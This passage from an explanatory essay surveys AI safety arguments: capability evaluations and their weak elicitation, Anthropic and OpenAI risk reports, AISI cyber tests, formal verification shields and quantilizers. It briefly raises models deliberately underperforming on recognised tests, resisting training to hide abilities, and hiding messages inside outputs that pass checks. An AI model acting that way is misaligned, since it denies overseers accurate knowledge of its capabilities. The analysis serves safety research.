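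A proxy can also test an ability that isn't needed to cause a catastrophe. An AI system that can't open a Mechanical Turk account might persuade a person to open one for it, or find another source of money, so failing that test would be very weak evidence that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe.

Weak elicitation is harder to spot. A test score gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts or tools might raise it. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability requires an upper bound.

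To get closer to the maximum, Clymer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the model on the proxy task. People carry out the task, and the developer trains the model to imitate records of what they did. If the model still fails, that is strong evidence that it can't do the task the way those people did. Another method, reinforcement learning, lets the model try the task and rewards it for success. Failure is then weaker evidence, because a model that never happens to succeed gets no rewards to learn from.

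Even fine-tuning a model to imitate demonstrations of a task can fail to reveal a capability. The demonstrations may be too few or too similar, the training may go wrong, or the model may have its own method that nobody demonstrated. A sufficiently advanced model might resist the training to hide what it can do, and one that recognises a test could deliberately underperform. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the assumptions behind this use of fine-tuning were not yet well understood by researchers.

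A correct result can also go out of date. Anyone can train an openly published model further, and programmers keep finding better ways to use existing models, such as giving them more time to reason. A developer can watch for such improvements and withdraw a model that becomes dangerous, but withdrawing it works only if nobody else has a copy.

Small chances of error at each of the five steps add up, as in the safety arguments for colliders. Clymer and colleagues want developers to make the conclusion more secure by demonstrating a margin of safety. Developers would test the model on easier versions of the dangerous task and find the hardest one it can do. The margin is the difference in difficulty between that version and the real task.

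### A survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report makes an inability argument about Claude Opus 4.6. The threat is a model that automates research and development, which could upset the balance of power between countries or speed up AI progress to an extreme degree. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from this "very low" because it believed Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in key fields and was not very close to doing so. It used AI research as an early proxy for the other fields, and compared the model with an entry-level researcher at the company.

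| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from a public software benchmark | Solved about 21 of 45 on average |
| First in-house set of AI research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Second in-house set of AI research tasks | Scored 0.613, against a limit of 0.6 for ruling out entry-level ability |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought it met the threshold |
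| Pace of improvement from model to model | Roughly steady, with low confidence |

The first in-house set was largely saturated: scores were already too high for it to measure much further improvement. On the second, the model exceeded the limit that the test's designer had chosen. A model that passes a proxy test may still lack the dangerous capability, but the developer then needs other evidence to show that. Anthropic relied mainly on the survey.

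The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Staff thought that it couldn't manage vague, week-long tasks on its own and that it didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They were much less certain how useful it already was, with estimates of their productivity gain ranging from 30% to 700%.

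METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is highly critical of the staff survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at one in a million. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

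Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in summaries of these conversations, but pointed out that questioning only the people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result. One of the five never directly answered the question again, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR treated this as a significant problem in its original review, but dropped the criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

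The survey's wording may have influenced the answers too. It opened with a statement that Anthropic would use the results to rule a higher risk level in or out, and its most important question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that staff could answer that question accurately, because its own trials had found that people are poor at estimating how AI affects their work.

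METR objected more broadly that ruling out full automation of AI research doesn't rule out catastrophe, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction of research. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. It thought this was likely, but Anthropic had only asserted it.

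METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 supported this conclusion, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was substantially automating any dangerous field of science. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. The conclusion was probably right, but most of the convincing evidence came from outside Anthropic's argument, and some of it came after the release.

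This level of outside scrutiny depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic shared unpublished material. It kept a general right to veto publication of the review but removed nothing. METR sent Anthropic the finished review on 27 April, more than two months after the risk report. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

### Less confidence with each model

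The tests were even less useful for Mythos Preview. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessments, the model beat the best human performance on every task in the automated research tests. Anthropic surveyed 18 people this time and still concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

The summary also gives a newer definition of the threshold, which a model reaches by either replacing Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerating AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The second condition covers the kind of danger METR had in mind. It is also harder to measure, because individual productivity is not the same as overall progress. Anthropic thinks that making each researcher about four times as productive would not double the pace of progress.

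In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" to "low". A news story carried by Webull reports that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, though Anthropic did not yet believe it was twice as fast. Anthropic said it was less confident because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

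Anthropic had also built a harder test, CoBench, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August report. In this test, a model has to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the rest, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

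This is closer to a safety margin than anything in the February report. Model 2 is 22 percentage points below the threshold, and three more gains like its gain over Mythos Preview would take a model past it. But the 85% threshold is a judgement, and a model with a lower score could still speed up research dangerously. The gain over Mythos Preview also looks smaller on another of Anthropic's measures, a broad index of ability. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on that index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. He suspects this is an underestimate, because Anthropic may have built the model specifically for internal work.

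### From no successes to no failures

In August 2026 OpenAI found that it could no longer make an inability argument about hacking. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the company's Critical threshold. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI had placed its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

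OpenAI reached this conclusion after a few days of testing, before it had shown that Astra met the definition. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. This is the right response when the evidence no longer supports an inability argument, because waiting for proof of danger would mean assuming the model is safe in the meantime.

The UK institute AISI later tested the finished model on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's earlier simulations had contained a way in that was planted for models to find, but this one did not. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with a security company, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

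AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into the network, while both newer models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra's 11 runs typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429 each, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 each.

After twelve successes in a row, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is above about 78%. A short run of failures is much weaker evidence that a model can't do a task. At the same confidence level, a model that failed ten times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 26%.

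The conditions favoured the models. Nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave the models a head start, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly warns that the result does not show that someone with the public version could break into a real company. But generous conditions make a failure stronger evidence of inability, because a model that fails with its safeguards off and no defenders would very probably fail against a real company too. The test provided this evidence for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for its successor.

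AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", but the newer models solved it the first time AISI tested them. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers all three models. Until April, no model had completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company.

The jump was much less visible on easier tests. The security company Irregular separately tested individual hacking skills, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success in simulated network attacks rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Average success rose from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51% to 52% in avoiding detection. Models were already near the maximum score on most of these tests before GPT-6 Astra, so the tests could show little of its improvement.

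A simple calculation shows how small gains on single steps can add up to a large one on a whole task. If a task has n steps in a row and a model succeeds at each with probability q, it completes the task with probability

q^n

If a task has 20 steps, a model that succeeds at each one 85% of the time finishes in about 4% of attempts. At 98% per step, it finishes in 67%. This is a rough picture, because real attacks allow second tries and some steps are harder than others. But it explains why a model can fail a long task almost every time and still be close to mastering it. Testers who record only whether a model finishes will see no improvement until late. Scores on the separate steps give an earlier warning, as long as the model isn't already scoring near the maximum on them.

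Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI describes its network as having stronger security controls, yet the same model attacked it successfully in every completed run. The two organisations may define a hardened target differently. A developer could not have used Irregular's finding to claim that the model was unable to break into well-defended networks without saying exactly how well defended those networks were.

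### Trials with people

In biology, a proxy test is a weaker guide to the real danger, because making a weapon takes laboratory work as well as knowledge. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored far above human experts on multiple-choice questions about virology, but someone with all the right answers might still fail in the laboratory. A direct trial avoids much of this uncertainty by measuring what people can do with a model's help.

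*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports such a trial. In it, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory and were randomly assigned to work with or without help from AI models. The models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks. This is better evidence about what novices could do with those models than any written test, and it is some reassurance about the models of 2025.

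There may be a real difference between two groups even when a trial finds "no significant difference". Suppose, as an invented example, that the two groups were about equal in size and 8 people in each, roughly one in ten, completed the tasks. The best estimate of the models' benefit would be zero, but the 95% confidence interval would extend nearly 10 percentage points in either direction. The trial could not rule out that the models almost doubled a novice's chance of success. Ruling out a smaller benefit would take many more participants.

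The trial therefore puts an upper limit on how much models from mid-2025 helped novices with those tasks. It gives no limit for later models, or for people with scientific training, who might make better use of a model's advice. By December 2026 the models in the trial were about a year and a half old. A laboratory trial takes months to organise, run and analyse, so its results will usually describe models that companies have already replaced.

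If a developer has shown that its strongest model lacks a dangerous capability, it can extend that conclusion to a weaker model by comparing the two, without repeating every test. Anthropic made this kind of comparison in May 2026, when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not go beyond the abilities of the company's most capable model. But the result of the trial by Hong and colleagues can't be extended to the much stronger models that followed.

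Anthropic now makes its inability argument about a more extreme threat. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and already treats its recent models as having reached the lower one, which covers known weapons. The higher one covers new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not help even a well-resourced team produce such weapons, and rated the risk "low" but with substantial uncertainty. In November, it judged that the much stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either.

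Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement in his post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but he doubted that such tests would detect a step change in advance. AISI's results from the following month support his doubt, since one OpenAI model failed every attempt and the next succeeded in every completed run. Capabilities in biology may advance more gradually, because physical experiments take time however capable the model is. But nobody can run a direct trial of making a new weapon, so the argument that a model lacks this capability has to rely on proxies.

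The threat model may also have a gap. In his commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had narrowed its definition of the higher threshold to models that could replace scarce human expertise. He considered that a reasonable main scenario, but worried about leaving out other ways a model might help. A dangerous model could then stay below the threshold.

### How much room is enough

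An inability argument is strongest when a model fails at tasks that any route to catastrophe would require. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, which they consider unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They still think it is hard to rule out that better tools could make it dangerous, so they ask for a large margin. With a model that weak, a missed elicitation trick or a slightly unsuitable proxy would hardly matter, because the argument would fail only if the evaluation had enormously underestimated the model's ability.

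For some tasks, researchers can put rough units on the margin. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes about half the time. Suppose a dangerous project would take a person H hours, a model has a horizon of h hours, and horizons double every d months. The horizon will match the length of the project after

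t = d × log₂(H/h) months

If the project takes 640 hours and the horizon is 10 hours and doubles every four months, the horizon will reach 640 hours in two years. If the horizon is already 320 hours, it will get there in four months. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, so in the second case the argument could stop holding before the next report.

The true margin could be much smaller than this calculation suggests. A model whose horizon equals the length of a project would complete it about half the time, but a catastrophe might need only one success in many attempts, which a model could achieve well before its horizon was that long. Time is also a crude measure of difficulty, and software tasks may be a poor guide to laboratory work. The calculation is still useful for deciding when to test again, as long as it isn't treated as a limit.

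Near the threshold, errors that were harmless for GPT-2 can reverse the conclusion. A better prompt or a few months of progress in tools might be enough to take a model past it. Developers also most want an answer for models near the threshold, because useful and dangerous abilities overlap. Clymer and colleagues expect that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the capabilities on their list, such as supporting itself financially on the internet. They therefore rate inability arguments as strong for weak models but poorly suited to very capable ones.

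*Safety cases for frontier AI* likewise expects developers to turn to arguments that a model will not use its dangerous capabilities to cause unacceptable harm. By February 2026, Anthropic had already stopped relying on its models lacking dangerous capabilities related to known biological weapons. Its case for Opus 4.6 depended on filters that block dangerous answers, checks on users who are exempt from those filters, and security against theft of the model.

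## Proving that permitted actions are safe

When a developer can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, it can try to limit how the model uses that capability. Blocking every action that doesn't pass a safety check is stricter than filtering the model's answers. Because this limits which actions take effect, the developer doesn't need a theory of how the model works or what its goals are. The premise linking this limit to safety is that no sequence of permitted actions can cause a catastrophe, which depends on what the actions do in the world.

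### From fixed outputs to shields

The simplest check is a fixed list of outputs. Suppose a model sorts medical scans, and separate software passes on only the words "normal" or "see a doctor". The model may sort a scan wrongly, but it can't send an email. An agent has to be able to do more, so developers give it permissions, such as the right to read certain files without changing them. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had acted on real websites during tests, which is evidence that developers may not enforce a restriction they intend.

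Even a well-enforced permission usually covers one action at a time. A pump limited to 10 milligrams of a drug per dose can still kill a patient by giving a dose every minute. To prevent this, the check has to cover the situation each action would lead to. Computer scientists call such a check a shield. Its designers choose an invariant, a condition that should hold at every step, and the shield permits an action only if the invariant will still hold afterwards. If the invariant holds at the start, it holds after the first action, therefore also after the second, and so on.

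### A drug controller

Let s be the amount of a drug in a patient's body, in milligrams, just after one dose, and let d be the next dose. The designers assume that the body clears half the stock between doses. After the next dose the stock is

s' = 0.5s + d

The stock must never exceed 10 milligrams, so the shield permits only doses that satisfy

d ≤ 10 − 0.5s

If the stock is 6 milligrams, the largest permitted dose is 7, and the shield blocks a request for 50. Putting the largest permitted dose into the first equation gives

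s' ≤ 0.5s + (10 − 0.5s) = 10

If a patient's stock starts at or below 10 milligrams, it therefore never exceeds that limit, no matter how many doses the patient receives. A permitted dose always exists, because zero passes the check. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI system chooses doses, so even a system that tried to poison the patient by requesting the maximum permitted dose every time could not raise the stock above 10 milligrams.

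Now suppose that the patient has weak kidneys and clears only a fifth of the stock, so that four fifths remain. If the system keeps requesting the maximum, the same shield gives

s' = 0.8s + (10 − 0.5s) = 0.3s + 10

Starting from zero, the stock rises to 10, 13, 13.9 and 14.2 milligrams and settles near 14.3, so the patient gets an overdose. The proof is still correct, because it shows only what follows if half the drug clears.

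The figure of 14.3 depends on the shield measuring the real stock before each dose. If the shield instead calculates the stock from its own equation, it will get 10 every time and permit another 5 milligrams, so the real stock will climb towards 25.

The designers can protect patients who clear the drug slowly by assuming the worst, as the physicists did when they assumed a cross section of 2 barns for nitrogen. If no patient keeps more than four fifths of the stock, the rule d ≤ 10 − 0.8s keeps everyone at or below 10 milligrams. But an ordinary patient on repeated maximum doses then settles at about 7.7 milligrams instead of 10. If the drug works only above 9, the new shield prevents overdoses but also leaves most patients without effective treatment. The proof doesn't rule this out, because the invariant only concerns overdoses, and giving no drug would satisfy it.

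Many systems have no fallback as simple as a zero dose. A car at speed, for example, can't just stop steering. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann describes a design for such cases. An advanced controller, which nobody needs to trust, runs the system as long as a simpler backup controller could still return it to safety. The shield checks a couple of steps ahead and switches to the backup before recovery becomes impossible. If a car's brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed v, so at 90 metres from a wall the shield would permit at most 30 metres per second. On ice the brakes are weaker, so this proof fails, like the one about kidneys, because it relies on a false assumption.

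### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building advanced AI systems around proofs of this kind. Their design has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change the world. In the drug example it is the equation s' = 0.5s + d.
- The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, such as a stock of at most 10 milligrams.
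- The verifier shows that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The three lines of algebra above did this job.

The verifier can prove an upper bound on the probability of failure instead of proving that failure is impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful systems to be responsible for providing such guarantees, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants are. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. With better theory, engineers cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

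There are two reasons to look for proofs about actions instead of about the network that chooses them. First, the system being acted on may be simpler than the network. The rules of chess are much simpler than any program that plays chess well, and a model of a power grid may be simpler than the AI system running it. Second, a proof is far easier to check than to find. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, so an untrusted AI system can search for one. If it makes a mistake or tries to cheat, the checker rejects the proof.

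Neither reason helps if the world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A simulator learned from data that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that hand-built models may not be accurate enough for systems that deal with people or the economy, so machine learning would have to supply at least part of the model.

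Learned models are good at prediction, but that is different from working out what an action would cause. Zou (2026) explains in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a model can learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions without representing what happens to safety when visibility gets worse. The drug controller could have a similar problem. Doctors tend to give larger doses to patients who clear a drug quickly, so a model trained on their records might learn that larger doses go with lower stocks of the drug in the body. It could predict those records well, but it would be disastrous in a shield because it would predict that giving a patient a larger dose lowers the stock.

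Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps stays safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step, the guarantee is about 90% over a thousand steps and only 37% over ten thousand. Guaranteeing 99.9% over ten thousand steps requires an error rate of about 1 in 10 million. If the only evidence for that rate comes from comparing the model's predictions with reality, the rule of three requires 30 million comparisons without an error. The proof then only moves the testing from the AI system to the world model. That is still progress if many systems can share one model, because the model needs to be tested only once.

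Critics often say that the world is too complicated to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and in that case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an agent can succeed with a less accurate model than a safety proof needs. It can correct its course instead of forecasting far ahead, and it needs only one plan that works, whereas a proof has to cover every sequence of permitted actions. A shield can make corrections too, though. Measuring the stock before each dose held the slow patient at 14.3 milligrams instead of 25.

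### What proofs now deliver

Engineers have used formal verification, meaning proof that a computer can check, for decades, but mostly on small programs. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The American defence research agency DARPA later had experts attack real systems, including a helicopter with people on board, that used seL4 and other verified components. The verified parts withstood the attacks.

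AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the company's work with its partner Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs and check for crashes. The team turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then had to prove that the program would not crash on any input up to a set size.

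EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives that size as 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of up to 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never try a noticeable fraction of them, but the proofs cover them all. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs are about 180 million lines long. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a flaw in a widely used library for reading XML files that let certain inputs overflow the program's memory.

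The comparison with seL4 makes the new work look slightly stronger than it is. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification describes, while most of the new proofs show only that a program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square could meet this weaker standard. Still, going from one small kernel in 20 person-years to 123 libraries in a single project is an enormous change, and makes proofs practical for ordinary software.

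### Properties of code and properties of the world

All these proofs concern code running on a mathematical model of a computer, and a real computer contains more than the model does. For the 123 libraries, that was a model of one type of chip, RISC-V, and of the Linux operating system. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes tests of a verified version of zlib, a program for compressing data. The tests revealed a memory error in the runtime, the unverified supporting software that the program needs to run.

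Hardware can also invalidate a proof. A proof about the code assumes that a stored bit keeps its value until the program changes it. But an attacker can repeatedly read one row of memory to disturb the electric charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have compromised formally verified systems through their hardware, and want proofs that also cover the chips.

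Another gap is that a proof about a computer system doesn't cover what happens outside it. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) uses traffic lights to illustrate TLA+, a language for specifying systems. An engineer can prove that at most one light is ever green, but whether cars collide also depends on drivers stopping at red, and drivers aren't part of the light controller's code. Wayne also points out that engineers can verify a property only after someone has stated it.

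This is where most of the remaining work lies. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) welcome a case in which Claude formalised part of Anthropic's software and produced 16 fixes from a couple of short prompts. They add that such a run finds bugs without proving the code correct, and that the main difficulty is now choosing specifications and models rather than writing proofs. Their company sells verification services, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the traffic-light and drug-controller examples both support it.

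Engineers can now hope to prove, for realistic programs, that an agent's software never opens a network connection, which is a property of the code. But whether the agent ever helps cause a pandemic is a property of the world, and the proof bears on it only under a threat model in which the agent needs the network to do so.

### What undecidability rules out

Some people argue that nobody could verify a powerful AI system, even in principle, because of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem is about properties of what programs compute, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

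Alfonseca and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). Suppose we had a perfect harm checker, an algorithm that could correctly determine whether running any given program would harm people. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in isolation and then harms people if P finishes. The new program would harm people exactly when P finishes, so we could use the harm checker to determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs, so a perfect harm checker can't exist.

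The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that must give the right answer for every possible program. A safety engineer can instead use a checker that answers either "proved safe" or "not proved safe", and run only the programs proved safe. The theorems imply that any such checker will reject some safe programs. This makes the checker less useful, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee for the programs that pass.

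Engineers can also write programs that are easy to check. No method can decide whether an arbitrary program finishes, but a program that only adds two numbers clearly does. The drug shield needs one multiplication, one subtraction and one comparison. It never examines the program that chose the dose, so that program can be arbitrarily complicated.

The difficulty returns when the permitted actions include running new code. A shield for a programming agent has to check many programs, and no shield can correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe. The agent would have to supply a proof of safety with each program, and the shield would reject any program without one. Before 2026, this requirement would have made a programming agent useless. The work on the 123 libraries suggests that it may become practical for narrow properties such as freedom from memory errors.

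### Dickson's objections and Ammann's replies

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the most detailed criticism of guaranteed safe AI. Dickson accepts proofs about software but objects that advocates expect similar proofs about physical events. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers proved that software on its landing computer was free of certain design errors. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

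He argues that for most serious AI threats we lack both an accurate enough model and the initial data to run it. To prove that a new virus is harmless, for example, he thinks we would have to simulate its effects on an entire human body. He expects AI to help with writing proofs, but not with modelling until AI is already dangerous. Even with a proof that some machine is safe, a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine they are buying is the one the proof describes.

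Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers the point about models by separating accuracy from precision. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be perfectly accurate without giving the exact value. To support a guarantee, a model has to include everything that could happen, but it may also include things that couldn't. Formal methods researchers call this a sound over-approximation, and the rule that assumed every patient might keep four fifths of the drug is an example.

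A monitor can catch some of the remaining errors by comparing the model's predictions with what happens and switching to a backup when they differ. With the original drug rule, the model predicts a stock of 10 milligrams after the second dose, but the slow patient has 13. If the monitor then stops the drug, the stock falls to 10.4 and then to 8.3. The overdose is smaller and shorter, but it still happens. Such a warning would come too late for a catastrophe that a single action can set off.

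On viruses, Ammann replies that it would be enough to check each protein the virus makes against each protein on the surface of human cells, without simulating a body. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect people. This is a clever way to avoid an impossible simulation, but the check is still beyond present science. The check would need its own guarantee that it never overlooks a dangerous pair. It would also pass a virus that destroys wheat, so preventing other biological catastrophes would take further specifications.

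Ammann suggests using cryptographic authentication, backed by tamper-resistant hardware, to establish which machine a proof belongs to. That would prevent someone from swapping the software, but the buyer would still have to trust whoever made and inspected the hardware.

Ammann also acknowledges that the approach has limits. It suits areas with solid scientific understanding and without chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It doesn't suit problems that depend on what particular individuals do, or chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. Nor is it meant for systems so advanced that they could discover and exploit new physics from inside a computer. Ammann thus concedes much of what Dickson claimed, since the threats that worry people most tend to involve general-purpose models and individual human choices.

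Since 2024, AI has transformed the writing of proofs, as both expected. Specifications and models remain the hard part, as Dickson predicted. But AI systems that can write specifications from existing tests arrived sooner than his argument suggested, at least for software.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest attempt to build guaranteed safe AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple founded it, and Ammann now directs it. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in the physical economy under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a verifier that every output must pass.

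The programme has since changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled its plan to train specialised AI systems to write models and proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon be able to do this anyway. ARIA then dropped the next phase of its work on physical systems and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had supposed high-risk AI might not become openly available, but events had shown otherwise.

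In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient. It is building open-source tools for AI agents that write proofs, and it has given £22 million to eight projects on securing widely used software and hardware. The projects' aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android phones. The programme ends in 2027.

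These decisions are sensible, and nobody at ARIA has claimed that the original design was unsound. But the decisions change which argument the work can support. A gatekeeper limits what an AI system can do, whereas verified software limits what any attacker, human or AI, can do to one target and does not protect others. The gatekeeper argument also assumes that every dangerous system is behind a gatekeeper, which no proof can establish. For example, a proof about one company's model does not limit a model that anyone can download and run without a gatekeeper.

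### Usefulness, and the people who act on outputs

Even a shield that works blocks some good actions, and it has to block more of them when its proof assumes less about the world. Ammann accepts that the check on viral proteins would also block some helpful gene therapies, which use modified viruses to carry genes into cells. The most cautious rule for the drug controller would assume nothing about clearance and permit only d ≤ 10 − s. This rule keeps every patient's level at or below 10 milligrams, but it also stops an ordinary patient's level from settling above 6.7.

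A company that accepts this loss may fall behind one that doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that once people have a good specification and world model, they can reuse them to check each new AI system with little extra work. But reuse wouldn't recover the useful actions that the shield blocks.

The hardest actions to check are messages to people. An agent with no network access can ask an engineer to run a script on another machine. The shield checks only the request, and the engineer takes the action that the agent could not. The same problem arises when an agent proposes a molecule that a chemist then makes, or gives advice that a minister follows.

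Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model shouldn't try to predict people. It can list the things a person might do, and the verifier can require safety for all of them, much as the cautious drug rule covered every rate of clearance. For a pandemic, however, no such list works. If it includes everything people are able to do, it includes somebody releasing a virus they already have, and the specification fails whatever the AI system writes. If it leaves that out, the proof assumes that nobody will release the virus, which is part of the danger it was meant to rule out.

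A more workable specification would limit how much an output adds to the risk. Ammann's programme thesis mentions upper bounds on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, while other researchers compare a system with trusted behaviour. Both approaches require estimating what readers would do with and without the output. Designers can find a safe worst case for a drug by measuring how quickly kidneys clear it, but no such measurement exists for everyone who might read an answer.

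Another option is to leave the system almost no choice of output. Critics worry that a clever system could hide harmful effects or messages inside solutions that pass every check. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring proof that a solution is the only correct one. For example, if someone asks for the prime factors of 8,051, smallest first, the only correct answer is 83 and 97. The system can only give that answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. Choosing one of a thousand acceptable designs carries about ten bits. The outputs people most want from AI, such as essays, diagnoses and factory plans, leave room for thousands of bits.

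## Limiting harm by staying close to trusted behaviour

A safety proof needs a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and nobody can write a complete one for essays, diagnoses or factory plans. Some researchers try to do without one by limiting how far an AI system can depart from a baseline policy, a trusted source of behaviour such as imitation of a careful employee. If the baseline rarely causes harm, a system that stays close enough to it will also rarely cause harm, including harm that nobody foresaw.

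### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, worked out a simple limit of this kind for a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. If a charity asks an AI system that maximises expected income for a way to raise money, the system will choose whichever plan scores highest, even if that plan is a fraud. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, considers the plans a trusted fundraiser might choose, weighted by how likely the fundraiser is to choose each one. It ranks them by expected income and picks at random from the best fraction q. If there are 1,000 equally likely plans and q is 0.01, it picks one of the best ten.

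If one of the 1,000 plans is a fraud that would raise more money than any other, the fundraiser has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing it. A maximiser would choose it every time. The quantilizer has a 1 in 10 chance, which is a hundred times the fundraiser's and the largest increase possible for any plan.

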